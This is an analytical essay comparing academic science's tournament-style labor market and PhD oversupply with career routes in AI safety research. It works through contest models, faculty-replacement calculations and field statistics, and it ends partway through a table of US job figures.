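# Tournament Labor Markets and PhD Oversupply in Academic Science as a Precedent for AI Safety Careers

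## Academic careers, AI safety careers and the question of surplus

Universities in the United States and many other countries train more researchers than they employ in permanent research posts. Economists and sociologists have studied this mismatch for about fifty years, and many describe academic science as a tournament, a labor market in which rewards depend on rank against rivals and not on how much a person produces. AI safety, the field of research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, is much younger and smaller. It also has competitive training programs and short-term money for beginners, so people considering a career in it may be able to learn from what happened in academic science. How much they can learn depends on whether the two labor markets work alike, and on what a "surplus" of researchers means.

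### The academic ladder

An academic career in the sciences has four steps. A student first earns a PhD, which takes about six years in the United States. In many fields the graduate then takes a postdoc, a temporary research job under a senior scientist. The next step is a tenure-track post, usually as an assistant professor, with about six years of probation. If the university approves the person's record, it grants tenure. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), as quoted by Inside Higher Ed, defines tenure as an indefinite appointment that the university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a program.

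Of the people who earned US science and engineering doctorates in 2024, 42.2% reported research assistantships or traineeships as their main source of support, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. Another 23.8% relied mainly on fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants, 19.5% on teaching assistantships, and 11.3% on their own resources. A research assistant typically works in a professor's laboratory and is paid from the professor's research grant, while the university pays teaching assistants to teach undergraduates. In engineering, 60.6% of graduates relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships, whereas 63.1% of those in mathematics and statistics relied mainly on teaching assistantships. The number of PhD places therefore probably depends more on research budgets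 in engineering and more on undergraduate enrollment in mathematics.

The federal government is the largest source of support for postdocs. The United States had 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in 2024, and the center's *Primary source of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health* lists federal money as the main support for 48.1% of them, the host institution's money for 25.2% and other domestic sources for 14.3%. The biological and biomedical sciences had about 20,000 postdocs in a year when they produced about 9,000 new PhDs. Computer science, the discipline closest to technical AI safety, had about 1,000 postdocs and 2,200 new PhDs. Some postdocs earned their doctorates abroad, so these figures don't show what share of new PhDs become postdocs, but a long postdoc is clearly much more common in biology than in computer science.

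At the tenure-track step the university generally takes on the salary itself, and tenure turns that salary into a commitment of several decades. This is one reason why the number of permanent posts changes slowly. Another is simple accounting. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, built a simulation of the US science and engineering faculty on the following identity:

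hires in a year = (posts that universities can support − professors now in post) + professors who leave that year

The number of posts that universities could support grew by only about 1.3% a year between 1995 and 2010, so most openings had to come from departures. In a hypothetical university system with 1,000 posts, where professors stay for thirty years on average, about 33 people leave each year and growth adds 13 posts, so 46 newcomers get jobs. If professors stay for thirty-five years instead, departures eventually fall to about 29 a year and newcomers to 42.

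American professors did start to stay longer. Universities could require tenured professors to retire at 70 until the end of 1993, when Congress let the exemption that allowed this expire. The share of science and engineering faculty aged 60 or over rose from 12% in 1995 to 24% in 2010. In Ghaffarzadegan and Xu's simulation, universities hired about 10,700 new professors in 2010 and would have hired 12,800 if the retirement rates of the late 1990s had continued. The two researchers checked this result against a natural experiment, using states that had abolished mandatory retirement a few years early as a comparison group. Universities that changed only when federal law required it went on to hire between 1.2 and 1.9 fewer new professors per institution per year than the comparison predicted, a drop of 16% to 23%. The simulation and the comparison agree fairly well, although the hiring counts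 are rough. They come from a sample survey of individuals, and in more than half of the yearly records for single institutions the sample contains no new hires.

Universities also do not always fill a vacated tenure-track post with another one. In an AAUP survey, 54% of institutions said they had replaced tenure lines with contingent appointments (jobs that cannot lead to tenure) in the previous five years, compared with 17% in 2004. The AAUP cautioned, according to Inside Higher Ed, that nobody knows how many tenure lines the institutions created over the same period. Based on the federal counts that Colby (2025) compiled for the AAUP in *Data Snapshot*, US colleges outside medicine had about 368,000 full-time tenured and tenure-track faculty in the fall of 2002 and about 375,000 in the fall of 2023, a net rise of 2%. Over the same years, full-time contingent posts grew by about 65%, and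 the number of graduate students whom universities employed to teach or do research grew by 40%.

### Routes into AI safety research

AI safety has no ladder of this kind. People take the available routes in different orders, skip some, and mostly end up with employers that do not offer tenure. The field is also growing quickly. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and encourages people to enter the field.

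Many people begin with a short course. BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021, and 80,000 Hours says nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field has little more than a thousand people, BlueDot's students would make up most of it, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions of the field.

The next stage is often a fellowship, a mentored research program of a few months that newcomers use as a route to jobs. MATS, a nonprofit, runs one of the leading programs. Its fellows spend ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, doing research under mentors from AI companies and research organizations. For its January to April 2027 session, MATS offers $6,400 a month along with housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Applicants first submit their background, written answers and a short reasoning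 test. Those who pass on the empirical track take standardized assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors then rank the applicants they would like to work with, and a matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' own. Other programs include SPAR for research and GovAI, IAPS and Horizon for policy. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support such programs, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. A single round of the IAPS fellowship drew thousands of applications.

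The main employers in AI safety are nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MATS draws its mentors from all three groups, so a fellow may spend some months working with a possible future employer. A fellowship is not compulsory. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers can apply right away for supporting roles in empirical research, even without a background in machine learning. It recommends a PhD from one of the top ten machine learning programs for people who want to lead research, and theoretical work for people who are very strong in mathematics. In AI safety, a PhD is therefore one route to seniority, whereas a professorship in the sciences nearly always requires one.

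Some people work as independent researchers on personal grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that made small grants to individuals and early-stage projects, in its last years mostly on risks from AI. A typical example, from the fund's list of disguised real applications, is a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. According to EA Funds, its parent organization, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 on average. Its managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that they have other work they consider more valuable, and that many more funders now make grants of this kind than in 2017. EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also accepts applications from individuals.

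Philanthropists pay for much of the training in AI safety, whereas in academic science the federal government and universities do. 80,000 Hours calls Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. It advises wealthy donors and directs their grants, which have totaled over $5 billion since 2014, most of it for causes other than AI. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017).

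### Three meanings of oversupply

In its plainest sense, "oversupply" means that universities graduate more PhDs than they hire as professors, which few people dispute. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports that a professor graduates an average of between 2.5 and 17 PhDs over a career, depending on the branch of engineering. If the number of faculty positions does not grow, only one of those graduates can replace the professor.

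Others use "surplus" to mean that there are more graduates than jobs that use their training, inside or outside universities. This is much harder to establish. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* describes the response to a magazine article by the journalist Beryl Lieff Benderly, which proposed, among other things, limiting the number of PhDs. More than 200 readers commented online. Most were angry about their prospects, and one unemployed PhD compared the system to indentured servitude. A minority answered that PhDs in the life sciences have very high employment rates, though not always in academia. Both groups could have been right, because the first was counting professorships and the second was counting jobs of any kind. But a high employment rate does not show that the jobs use the training, since a biologist who sells insurance also counts as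 employed.

Oversupply can also mean that more people entered a field than would have if they had known the odds. Oversupply in this sense depends less on the number of jobs than on what entrants believed. A student who knows that one graduate in ten becomes a professor, and who wants six years of research anyway, has made no mistake. Another student may expect a professorship, end up in a well-paid industrial laboratory that uses everything she learned, and still wish she had gone straight to industry. To find this kind of oversupply, researchers have to ask people what they expect, or tell them the true odds and see whether they change their plans.

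All of these meanings have counterparts in AI safety. There may be more fellows than lasting research jobs at safety organizations. There may also be more fellows than jobs anywhere that use what they learned, including ordinary machine learning engineering and technology policy. And some people may have entered the field because they misjudged their chances. The number of applicants is not enough to show whether any of these is true. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for and organizations may still struggle to fill the post. EA Funds argues instead that the field has many programs for developing people but too few organizations that can hire them. On this view, the problem is absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers that a field can take on in a year given its senior staff, posts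 and money. Both organizations had a stake in their claims, since EA Funds was raising money to start new organizations and 80,000 Hours was recruiting.

### Four tests

Even a large surplus would not be enough to show that AI safety careers resemble academic ones, because a sudden burst of public interest could also produce one. Critics describe the academic pattern as having four parts, and a labor market can have some of them without the others.

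In a tournament labor market, rewards depend on rank. When a university has one post, the best candidate gets it and a runner-up who is almost as good gets nothing. An employer can instead hire by a fixed standard, taking everyone who meets it while the money lasts and leaving the post empty if nobody does. When there are many applicants and few posts, the two practices look similar from outside, and unfilled vacancies are one of the better signs of which is in use. AI safety shows signs of both, since MATS mentors rank their applicants while some employers report that they cannot find anyone suitable.

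PhD admissions do not respond to the number of academic job openings. In most occupations, fewer people train when jobs become scarce, though often some years later, but graduate schools have other reasons to admit students. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* argues that American universities expanded their graduate programs to keep up with one another, while many were limiting the tenure-track posts for which those programs prepare people. The question for AI safety is whether fellowship programs set their size by the number of jobs their fellows can expect or by the money and mentors currently available.

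Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for the way early recognition brings later recognition and resources beyond what the quality of the work explains. The effect is difficult to demonstrate because able people tend to succeed both early and late, so early and late success would be correlated even in a perfectly fair system. Good evidence requires comparing people who were about equally promising at the start, where some succeeded early and others didn't, more or less by luck.

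People who fail to get a post often try again, and they lose time or earnings while they wait. Suppose that 300 people enter a field each year to compete for 100 posts, and that a third of those who fail give up each year while the rest try again. The queue grows until it holds 700 candidates, of whom 100 get posts, 200 leave and 400 wait for the next round. One entrant in three eventually succeeds, but only one candidate in seven does in any given year. Annual acceptance rates can therefore make a person's overall chances look worse than they are, and they don't show how many years people spend waiting. MATS encourages unsuccessful applicants to reapply and says that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, so AI safety has at least the beginnings of a queue. How much a person loses by waiting depends on their outside option, the best job they could have if they stopped competing.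 A software engineer who reapplies every few months from a well-paid job loses some evenings, while a postdoc who waits five years for a professorship may give up a large part of a career's earnings.

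## What tournament models say about effort and entry

Economists have several models of markets in which people compete for a limited number of rewards. The models differ in what decides the winner, so they predict different levels of effort and different numbers of entrants.

### Effort, luck and the prize spread

An employer who cannot easily measure what each worker produces may still be able to tell which of two workers did better. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked what happens if the employer pays by rank alone. In their simplest case, two equally able workers compete, and each produces

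output = effort + luck

Effort here means investment in skill over a whole career, and luck means everything outside the worker's control. The employer fixes a prize for the winner and a smaller one for the loser in advance. The difference between them is the prize spread. Each worker adds effort until

marginal cost of effort = prize spread × g(0)

The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of effort. The function g is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Extra effort changes the result only when the workers would otherwise have nearly tied, and g(0) measures how common such near ties are.

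Suppose effort e costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e, and each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Then g(0) is 1/(2 × 10 × √π), or about 0.028, so one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. With a prize spread of 100, that raises the expected prize by about 2.8, so each worker supplies about 2.8 units of effort. If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 20, near ties become half as common and effort falls to about 1.4.

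When the standard deviation of luck is only 2, the formula gives an effort of about 14, which would cost each worker about 100 for an even chance of gaining 100. Either worker would do better by making no effort, so the formula no longer describes a stable outcome. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the two workers make the same effort, so each wins half the time and luck decides the winner. Lazear and Rosen point out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although the person's skills do not. The president's salary is set high to make junior people work for the promotion. A professor may likewise be little better than the runner-up who left the field.

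Lazear and Rosen also show that, when workers do not mind risk, competition between firms leads to a pay spread that produces an efficient amount of effort. A firm that offers too large a spread loses its workers to one that demands less effort. Academic science has no obvious equivalent, because the value of a professorship depends on tenure rules, university budgets and prestige, and no single employer adjusts all three.

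The spread between prizes determines effort, while their general level affects only whether people enter. Lazear and Rosen also consider the case where workers know their own ability but employers do not. Both weak and strong workers then prefer the contest with the best competitors because its prizes are higher, so employers need credentials and past records to decide whom to admit. A field with attractive posts can therefore draw many applicants with poor chances, even if they all judge those chances correctly.

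### The lottery contest

The economist Gordon Tullock's lottery contest shows what happens as the number of rivals grows. It works like a raffle in which effort buys tickets, so a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If the prize is worth V, a contestant who spends x against rivals who together spend Y can expect a net gain of

V × x/(x + Y) − x

The contestant stops adding effort when one more unit adds exactly one unit to the expected prize, which happens when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal contestants, Y is (n − 1)x, and the solution is x = V(n − 1)/n². Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives this result and more general versions. For a prize worth 100, the formula gives the following figures.

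| Rivals | Effort by each | Total effort | Expected net gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 |

Each new entrant lowers the others' chances of winning, so they try a little less hard, but total effort rises toward the full value of the prize. Two rivals together put in effort worth half the prize, and twenty put in effort worth 95% of it.

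If anyone may enter a contest for a prize V, people keep joining until the expected net gain with n entrants, V/n², falls to ρ, the gain they could get elsewhere. The number of entrants is then √(V/ρ). A prize of 100 attracts ten people when the outside gain is 1 and twenty when it is 0.25. The entrants' combined effort is worth nearly as much as the prize, even though none of them has made a mistake.

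Overconfidence can make the crowding worse. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) extends the model to people who overestimate how much their effort improves their chances. More overconfidence brings in more entrants and can keep out people who judge their chances accurately. People also tend to spend more than the basic model predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites a series of laboratory experiments in which contestants together spent more than the prize was worth.

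Whether this effort is wasted depends on what it produces. Corchón distinguishes contests that a government would want to stop, such as lobbying for a monopoly, from contests that produce something useful and that it might want to subsidize, such as research. The discoveries a postdoc makes while competing for a job remain even if someone else gets it.

### Superstars

Rewards can also be very unequal without a tournament. In a separate 1981 article, Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn far more than others who are almost as good. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* explains, he answered that several mediocre singers are a poor substitute for one excellent singer, and that a single performance can serve a very large audience. A slightly better singer can therefore take much of the market.

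In Rosen's model, a star earns what audiences will pay for the work, so earnings grow with the audience. Tournament prizes are fixed in advance, so a larger audience has no effect unless it leads someone to add a prize. Economists still disagree about how much talent stars need. According to Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Rosen believed that stars are more talented than their rivals, but by far less than their success suggests. Adler's own theory allows stars to emerge among equally talented artists.

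Science probably contains both kinds of competition. Any number of readers can use one published method, so attention and citations may follow the superstar pattern, while competition for a department's single vacancy is closer to a tournament. Creating more posts would help the runners-up but would do little to even out attention across papers.

### Bioscience as a tournament

The labor economist Richard Freeman and four co-authors applied the tournament model to the biosciences in 2001. They compared the typical laboratory to a small family business, in which a senior scientist raises the money and relies on students and postdocs for labor. Finishing a key experiment a week before a rival can decide who gets the credit, so small differences in output lead to large differences in reward. One laboratory head told them that a lab had a better chance of being first with three postdocs who worked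 all the time than with two who had weekends free.

Their survey data showed that nearly a third of PhD biologists worked 60 hours a week or more, compared with 24% of other PhD scientists. Biologists also published about 40% more papers. Among biologists, working five more hours a week was associated with one additional publication, and each publication was associated with a salary about 0.9% higher. That is a small raise for the extra hours, so if rewards explain the long hours, the important reward is probably an independent research post or scientific recognition, neither of which the salary figures measure.

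The hours are consistent with a tournament, but also with other explanations. People who love research may work longer and publish more whatever the rewards. Lazear and Rosen found that an employer can get the same effort by paying a bonus to everyone who beats a fixed standard, so hard work does not show that rewards depend on rank. In the lottery contest, adding rivals makes each person work less, so crowding alone would not explain long hours in biology. Large prizes or frequent near ties are better candidates.

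Freeman and his co-authors also looked at entry. The median biologist spent 8 years getting a PhD and 3.8 years as a postdoc, almost 12 years in total, compared with less than 10 in 1970. Yet the biosciences' share of all new PhDs rose between 1989 and 1998. Over that period, non-US citizens' share of bioscience PhDs grew from 19.8% to 26.2%, and women's share from 37.5% to 43.3%. The group argued that supply did not fall as it normally would when prospects worsened, because laboratories could recruit from abroad. This agrees with the entry formula if foreign students had less attractive alternatives, since a lower outside gain brings in more contestants.

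Poor information may also have contributed. Freeman's group asked ten leading biology departments for data on the jobs their graduates got, and none had any available, although professional schools at some of the same universities readily supplied theirs. But most students the group surveyed in a Harvard bioscience course did not expect an easy route to a professorship. Of nearly 100 students, only 10% thought they had an excellent chance of a tenure-track job.

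### Waste in grant competitions

A firm benefits from its workers' effort, but a research funder has little use for proposals once it has chosen what to fund. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, built a model around this difference. Researchers have ideas of varying scientific value and decide how much work to put into their proposals. A strong proposal takes less work when the idea is good, so the competition helps the funder find good ideas, but it also takes up time that researchers would otherwise spend on research.

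Assume first that reviewers rank proposals perfectly and that researchers care only about the science. To win, a researcher must write a proposal so strong that the best person below the cutoff would not find it worthwhile to match. With the cost function in Gross and Bergstrom's main example, writing the proposal for a funded project of value v takes time that could have produced research worth c²/v, where c is the value of a project exactly at the cutoff. If the best possible idea is worth 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, the researcher with that idea loses 0.25 in research time and science gains 0.75. If money is tighter and the cutoff rises to 0.8, the same researcher loses 0.64 and science gains only 0.36. For a project at the cutoff, the lost research is worth as much as the project itself. When the funder can support only one of many proposals, the total waste equals the benefit, so science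 gains nothing.

Imperfect reviewing reduces the waste because top researchers have less reason to polish a proposal when reviewers cannot see the difference. Luck reduced effort in Lazear and Rosen's model for the same reason. The desire for promotion or prestige increases the waste, because it makes researchers work harder on proposals without changing which ones win. When awards are few, the program as a whole can then leave science worse off.

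Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, in which reviewers identify the worthwhile proposals and the funder draws winners from these. In their model, if 45% of proposals qualify for the draw, science gains as much per award as in an ordinary competition that funds 45%, even if the funder has money for only 15%. However, the average funded project is less valuable than it would be if reviewers chose the top 15%.

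The two researchers did not take the values in their examples from data, so the model can't be used to estimate how much real funders waste. They cite a survey of leading US universities in which faculty spent 19% of their research time on proposals. They also describe two failed attempts to reduce the work. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a two-stage application process in 2012, but the total workload hardly changed. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, and researchers spent more time on their proposals. Both results fit the idea that the value of winning determines effort, but two cases without comparison groups are weak evidence.

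Some of the effort is useful in itself. Gross and Bergstrom assume in their main example that researchers get back a third of what they put into a proposal, because writing it sharpens their ideas. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* argues that health organizations, by contrast, can rarely reuse material from failed proposals. For a fellowship, the loss is probably modest. If 2,000 people each spend five hours on an application, they spend about five working years in total. The years that people spend preparing for a field they never enter could matter much more.

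### Competition and risky research

Competition may also make researchers bolder. Scientists are rewarded for results rather than effort, so cautious researchers have reason to choose projects that are sure to produce something. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, modeled researchers who compete for a limited number of equal prizes, such as faculty jobs. Each researcher chooses how risky a project to pursue. Riskier projects are less likely to succeed but produce more valuable results when they do, and the most valuable results win the prizes.

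If everyone else picks projects with a 50% chance of success, a researcher can pick one with a 49% chance and beat them all whenever it works. Everyone has this incentive, so they all move toward riskier projects until the higher chance of failure outweighs the advantage. In a very large field with prizes for 30% of researchers, everyone ends up choosing projects with a 30% chance of success. Choices vary more in smaller groups, but people take considerable risks even when there are prizes for all but one of them.

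Established researchers can often decline to compete. Suppose an elite journal has room for a quarter of all studies, and publishing there is worth twice as much as publishing elsewhere. In a large field, half the researchers then try for the elite journal with projects that have a 50% chance of success, and the other half choose safe projects. If publishing there is worth at least four times as much, everyone tries for it, with a 25% chance of success. This choice may cause conflict within a laboratory, because a postdoc facing a tight job market needs a striking result while the tenured supervisor might prefer a safe one.

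This is an argument for some competition if scientists would otherwise be too cautious. But the model does not show that riskier research is more valuable on average. When researchers compete, only the ranking of their results matters, so they make the same choices whether a successful risky project is worth twice as much as a safe one or a hundred times as much. Competition could push someone from a guaranteed result worth 1 to a 30% chance of a result worth 2, which is worth 0.6 on average. Noisy judgments, which saved effort in the grant model, also weaken the push toward risk here, because they give researchers less reason to attempt ambitious work.

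### What a field gains from more entrants

The best candidate in a large pool is usually better than the best in a small one. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 people is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Adding 90 people to a pool of 10 therefore raises the average ability of the best candidate by 0.97 standard deviations, and adding another 900 raises it by only 0.73.

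These figures assume that the employer can identify the best person. If assessment scores and ability are both normally distributed but only partly correlated, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the ability of the person with the highest score is on average 0.77 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 10, 1.25 in a pool of 100 and 1.62 in a pool of 1,000. For a pool of 100, raising the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.65 would increase the expected ability of the person chosen by as much as adding 900 candidates. The accuracy of real selection panels would have to be measured.

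Most fields hire more than one person, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. If an employer with perfect judgment hires 100 of 1,000 candidates, those hired average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in ability. Doubling the pool to 2,000 raises this to 2.06. If the employer's judgment has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the larger pool adds only about 0.15 standard deviations. The gain could be even smaller if the added candidates are weaker than the first 1,000.

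In research, a small difference in ability might still matter a great deal. If a few people make most of the important discoveries, missing one of them could harm a field more than many wasted applications would. The normal distribution would also understate the gain if exceptional ability is more common than it implies. The field benefits from a better winner while the people who lose bear most of the burden, so its leaders can reasonably want more entrants than would be good for the entrants.

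### Where the models fit science badly

The models usually treat contestants as individuals, but teams do much of the work in science. Corchón also covers contests between groups whose members each decide how much to contribute. If each additional hour is more tiring than the last and the whole group enjoys the prize, members of a large group each do less than members of a small one, but the large group does more in total. A professorship, however, goes to one member of a team, who may have depended heavily on colleagues competing for similar posts.

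People also do research because they like it. If each unit of effort in the earlier two-worker example brings 5 units of enjoyment, effort rises from 2.8 to 7.8, and doubling the luck reduces it only to 6.4 instead of halving it.

Losers in the models often get nothing, but a scientist who fails to become a professor can usually find other work. The effect on entry depends on whether that work requires the training. In the lottery contest, a job that people can get without entering discourages entry, while a job open only to those who entered acts as a consolation prize and encourages it. With a main prize of 100 and an outside job worth 1, ten people enter. If losers receive a consolation prize of 0.5, about fourteen do. If the consolation prize is worth as much as the outside job, the model puts no limit on entry. A software job that requires no doctorate should therefore reduce the number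 of machine learning PhD students, whereas an industrial research job that requires one should increase it.

The simplest models also describe a single contest between equals. Academic careers have several rounds, and if there is a Matthew effect, winning an early round gives a researcher an advantage in the next that is unrelated to ability. The number of prizes can change too, which matters for a field growing as quickly as AI safety.

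A model can show what follows from its assumptions, but it takes evidence to tell whether science meets them. Long hours and crowded entry fit several models, so cases where the models' predictions differ provide better evidence. For example, if the strongest candidate for a post withdraws, the runner-up in a tournament always gets it, whereas an employer with a fixed standard may leave it empty.

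## Counts of PhD graduates and faculty posts

The odds of winning a prize in a tournament depend on the number of competitors and the number of prizes. Researchers have estimated both for academic science from degree records, faculty counts and lists of authors.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease can spread by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, applied the idea to universities. Their R0 is the average number of PhDs one professor graduates over a whole career:

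R0 = (PhDs graduated per year ÷ number of professors) × average career length in years

Suppose a department has 20 professors, graduates 8 PhDs a year, and keeps its professors for 20 years on average. Each professor graduates 0.4 PhDs a year, or 8 over a career, and this career total is called R0. If the department stays the same size, one professor leaves each year, so there is one opening for every eight new PhDs. The share of graduates who can become professors there is therefore 1/R0, or 12.5%.

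For US engineering, Larson and colleagues estimated an R0 of 7.8, meaning that 12.8% of graduates can get academic posts in a steady state. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 and got an average R0 of 8.1. The steady-state share of graduates who can get academic posts fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11% and 12%. The underlying data are imperfect, and the paper excludes 2019 because some of that year's faculty counts were more than double those of the surrounding years.

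Their calculation assumes an average career of 20 years, which is shorter than a full working life because some professors are denied tenure or move to jobs outside universities. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu's simulation also includes these early exits. If professors in the example retired later and stayed for 25 years, R0 would rise from 8 to 10 even if none of them took on more students per year.

Growth in the number of posts improves the odds:

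chance of a post = (1 + growth rate × career length) ÷ R0

If the example department grows by 1.3% a year, about the rate at which US universities added science and engineering posts between 1995 and 2010, the chance rises from 12.5% to about 16%. Employing all eight graduates would require growth of 35% a year. A young field can grow this fast for a while, and 80,000 Hours' estimates for AI safety imply even faster growth between 2017 and 2025. But fast growth can make a high R0 hard to notice. If the department had been growing at 35% and slowed to 5%, its openings would fall from eight a year to two, while the students it had already admitted would keep graduating.

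### Differences between fields

Yi Xue and Richard Larson extended the calculation to thirty disciplines in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table shows some of their results and the steady-state chance calculated from each.

| Discipline | R0 | Chance of a post with no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 7.6 | 13% |
| Engineering | 6.9 | 14% |
| Psychology | 4.6 | 22% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 4.0 | 25% |
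| Computer and information sciences | 3.4 | 29% |
| Physical sciences | 3.1 | 32% |
| Social sciences | 1.8 | 56% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1.5 | 67% |
| History | 1.0 | 100% |

Mathematics and history have low R0 values partly because colleges need many professors to teach undergraduates in those subjects. A professor at a college with no PhD program adds to the number of posts without adding any graduates. Differences in how many of these posts are counted may also explain why estimates for the same field disagree. In the engineering study's data, from the American Society for Engineering Education, R0 for computer science is about 8, more than twice Xue and Larson's figure. If the society's data leave out many small teaching colleges, the higher figure better reflects the odds of getting a post at a research university. Graduates willing to teach at small colleges have more openings.

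Within engineering, R0 also depends on how fields are defined. Environmental engineering appears to be the most crowded branch, with an R0 of 17.3, but some universities report their environmental engineers under a joint heading with civil engineering, where R0 is 3.7. When the researchers combined both categories with ordinary civil engineering, they got 6.3.

A 100% chance of a professorship would seem too high to most historians. The steady-state formula assumes that universities replace every departing professor with another on the tenure track, and many don't. It also ignores recessions. According to *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions*, 591 people who earned anthropology doctorates between 2004 and 2009 obtained US faculty posts, compared with 304 of those who graduated between 2010 and 2014. The average fell from about 99 per graduating year to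 61. Some of the later graduates were probably still looking, so the real decline may have been smaller.

*A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2015) estimated that there was one tenure-track position for every 6.3 biomedical PhD graduates, or a chance of about 16%. Surveys of graduates' jobs give a similar figure for biology. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* cites estimates that 14% of biology PhDs hold a tenure-track post five or six years after graduating, compared with 21% in physics and 23% in chemistry. The physics and chemistry figures are well below the 32% that Xue and Larson's R0 implies for the physical sciences. Some graduates need more than six years to find a post, some do not want one, and people with foreign doctorates take some of the openings.

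The odds in the life sciences were once much better. *From goal to outcome* reports that in the early 1980s, 44% of US citizens with biomedical PhDs were tenured or tenure-track professors. That figure covers people at all career stages, so it is not directly comparable with the 14%. *Shaping the Future of Research* provides a better comparison because it measures life science PhDs at the same point, five years after graduating. The share on the tenure track fell from 17.3% in 1993 to 10.6% in 2010. If postdocs had become longer, these figures may exaggerate the decline in graduates' eventual chances, because more future professors would still have been postdocs after five years.

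Graduates in the same field also have unequal odds of getting a faculty post. The engineering study cites an analysis of US faculty hiring in which nearly 80% of the tenure-track professors hired between 2011 and 2020 had trained at 20% of universities. Those universities also produce more PhDs, so this figure alone doesn't show their graduates' odds, but the average of one in eight is probably a poor estimate for most departments.

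### Graduates who want other jobs

R0 counts every PhD graduate as a candidate for a professorship, but many never wanted one, so an R0 of 8 does not mean that universities train eight times too many people. In a *Nature* survey of 3,253 graduate students, cited in the engineering study, fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If half of engineering graduates want a professorship, an R0 of 8.1 means about four candidates for each opening. There would be enough openings for all the candidates only if no more than about one in eight graduates wanted a professorship.

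Preferences are an unreliable correction, though, because they may depend on the odds of getting a faculty post. The engineering researchers link the declining interest in academic careers to the shortage of posts. Students who have given up on a professorship would give the same survey answer as those who never wanted one.

Larson and colleagues, who developed the measure, ask whether universities produce "more PhDs than needed", but conclude only that academia cannot absorb new PhDs at the rate it produces them. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues say that biomedical graduates who do not get faculty posts must find jobs outside academia or stay in lower-paid temporary positions. They consider the system unstable and see no easy solution, but recommend telling people the full risks of getting a PhD.

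A different objection is that R0 misrepresents why professors take on students. Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, point out that a professor may recruit students and postdocs because the laboratory needs their work now, without considering who will fill faculty posts in twenty years. On this view, one would expect a high R0 when laboratories have one leader and many junior staff. This explains the number of students, but it does not improve their odds of leading a laboratory if they hope to do so.

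### American figures up to 2024

US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in the year to June 2024, according to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, an annual report by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Science and engineering accounted for 45,929 of them, 65% more than in 2004, while doctorates in other fields fell by 15%. Computer and information sciences grew faster than most fields, rising from 2% to 5% of all doctorates since 2004, and grew by 11% in the last year.

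The AAUP counts about 375,000 full-time tenured and tenure-track professors outside medicine, which allows a rough estimate of faculty openings. If professors stay for 20 years on average and their number does not change, about 19,000 posts open each year, or one for every three new PhDs. If they stay for 30 years, about 12,500 posts open, or one for every four or five. Both estimates combine research universities with teaching colleges, and fields as different as biology and history, so they are of little use to any particular graduate.

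Among PhD graduates who had a definite job in the United States other than a postdoc, the share going to academic employers fell from 56% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. In computer science it fell from 53% to 28%, and in mathematics from 73% to 39%. However, the headcounts in NCSES's notes do not show a collapse in academic hiring.

| Field | Academic jobs, 2004 | All jobs, 2004 | Academic jobs, 2024 | All jobs, 2024 |
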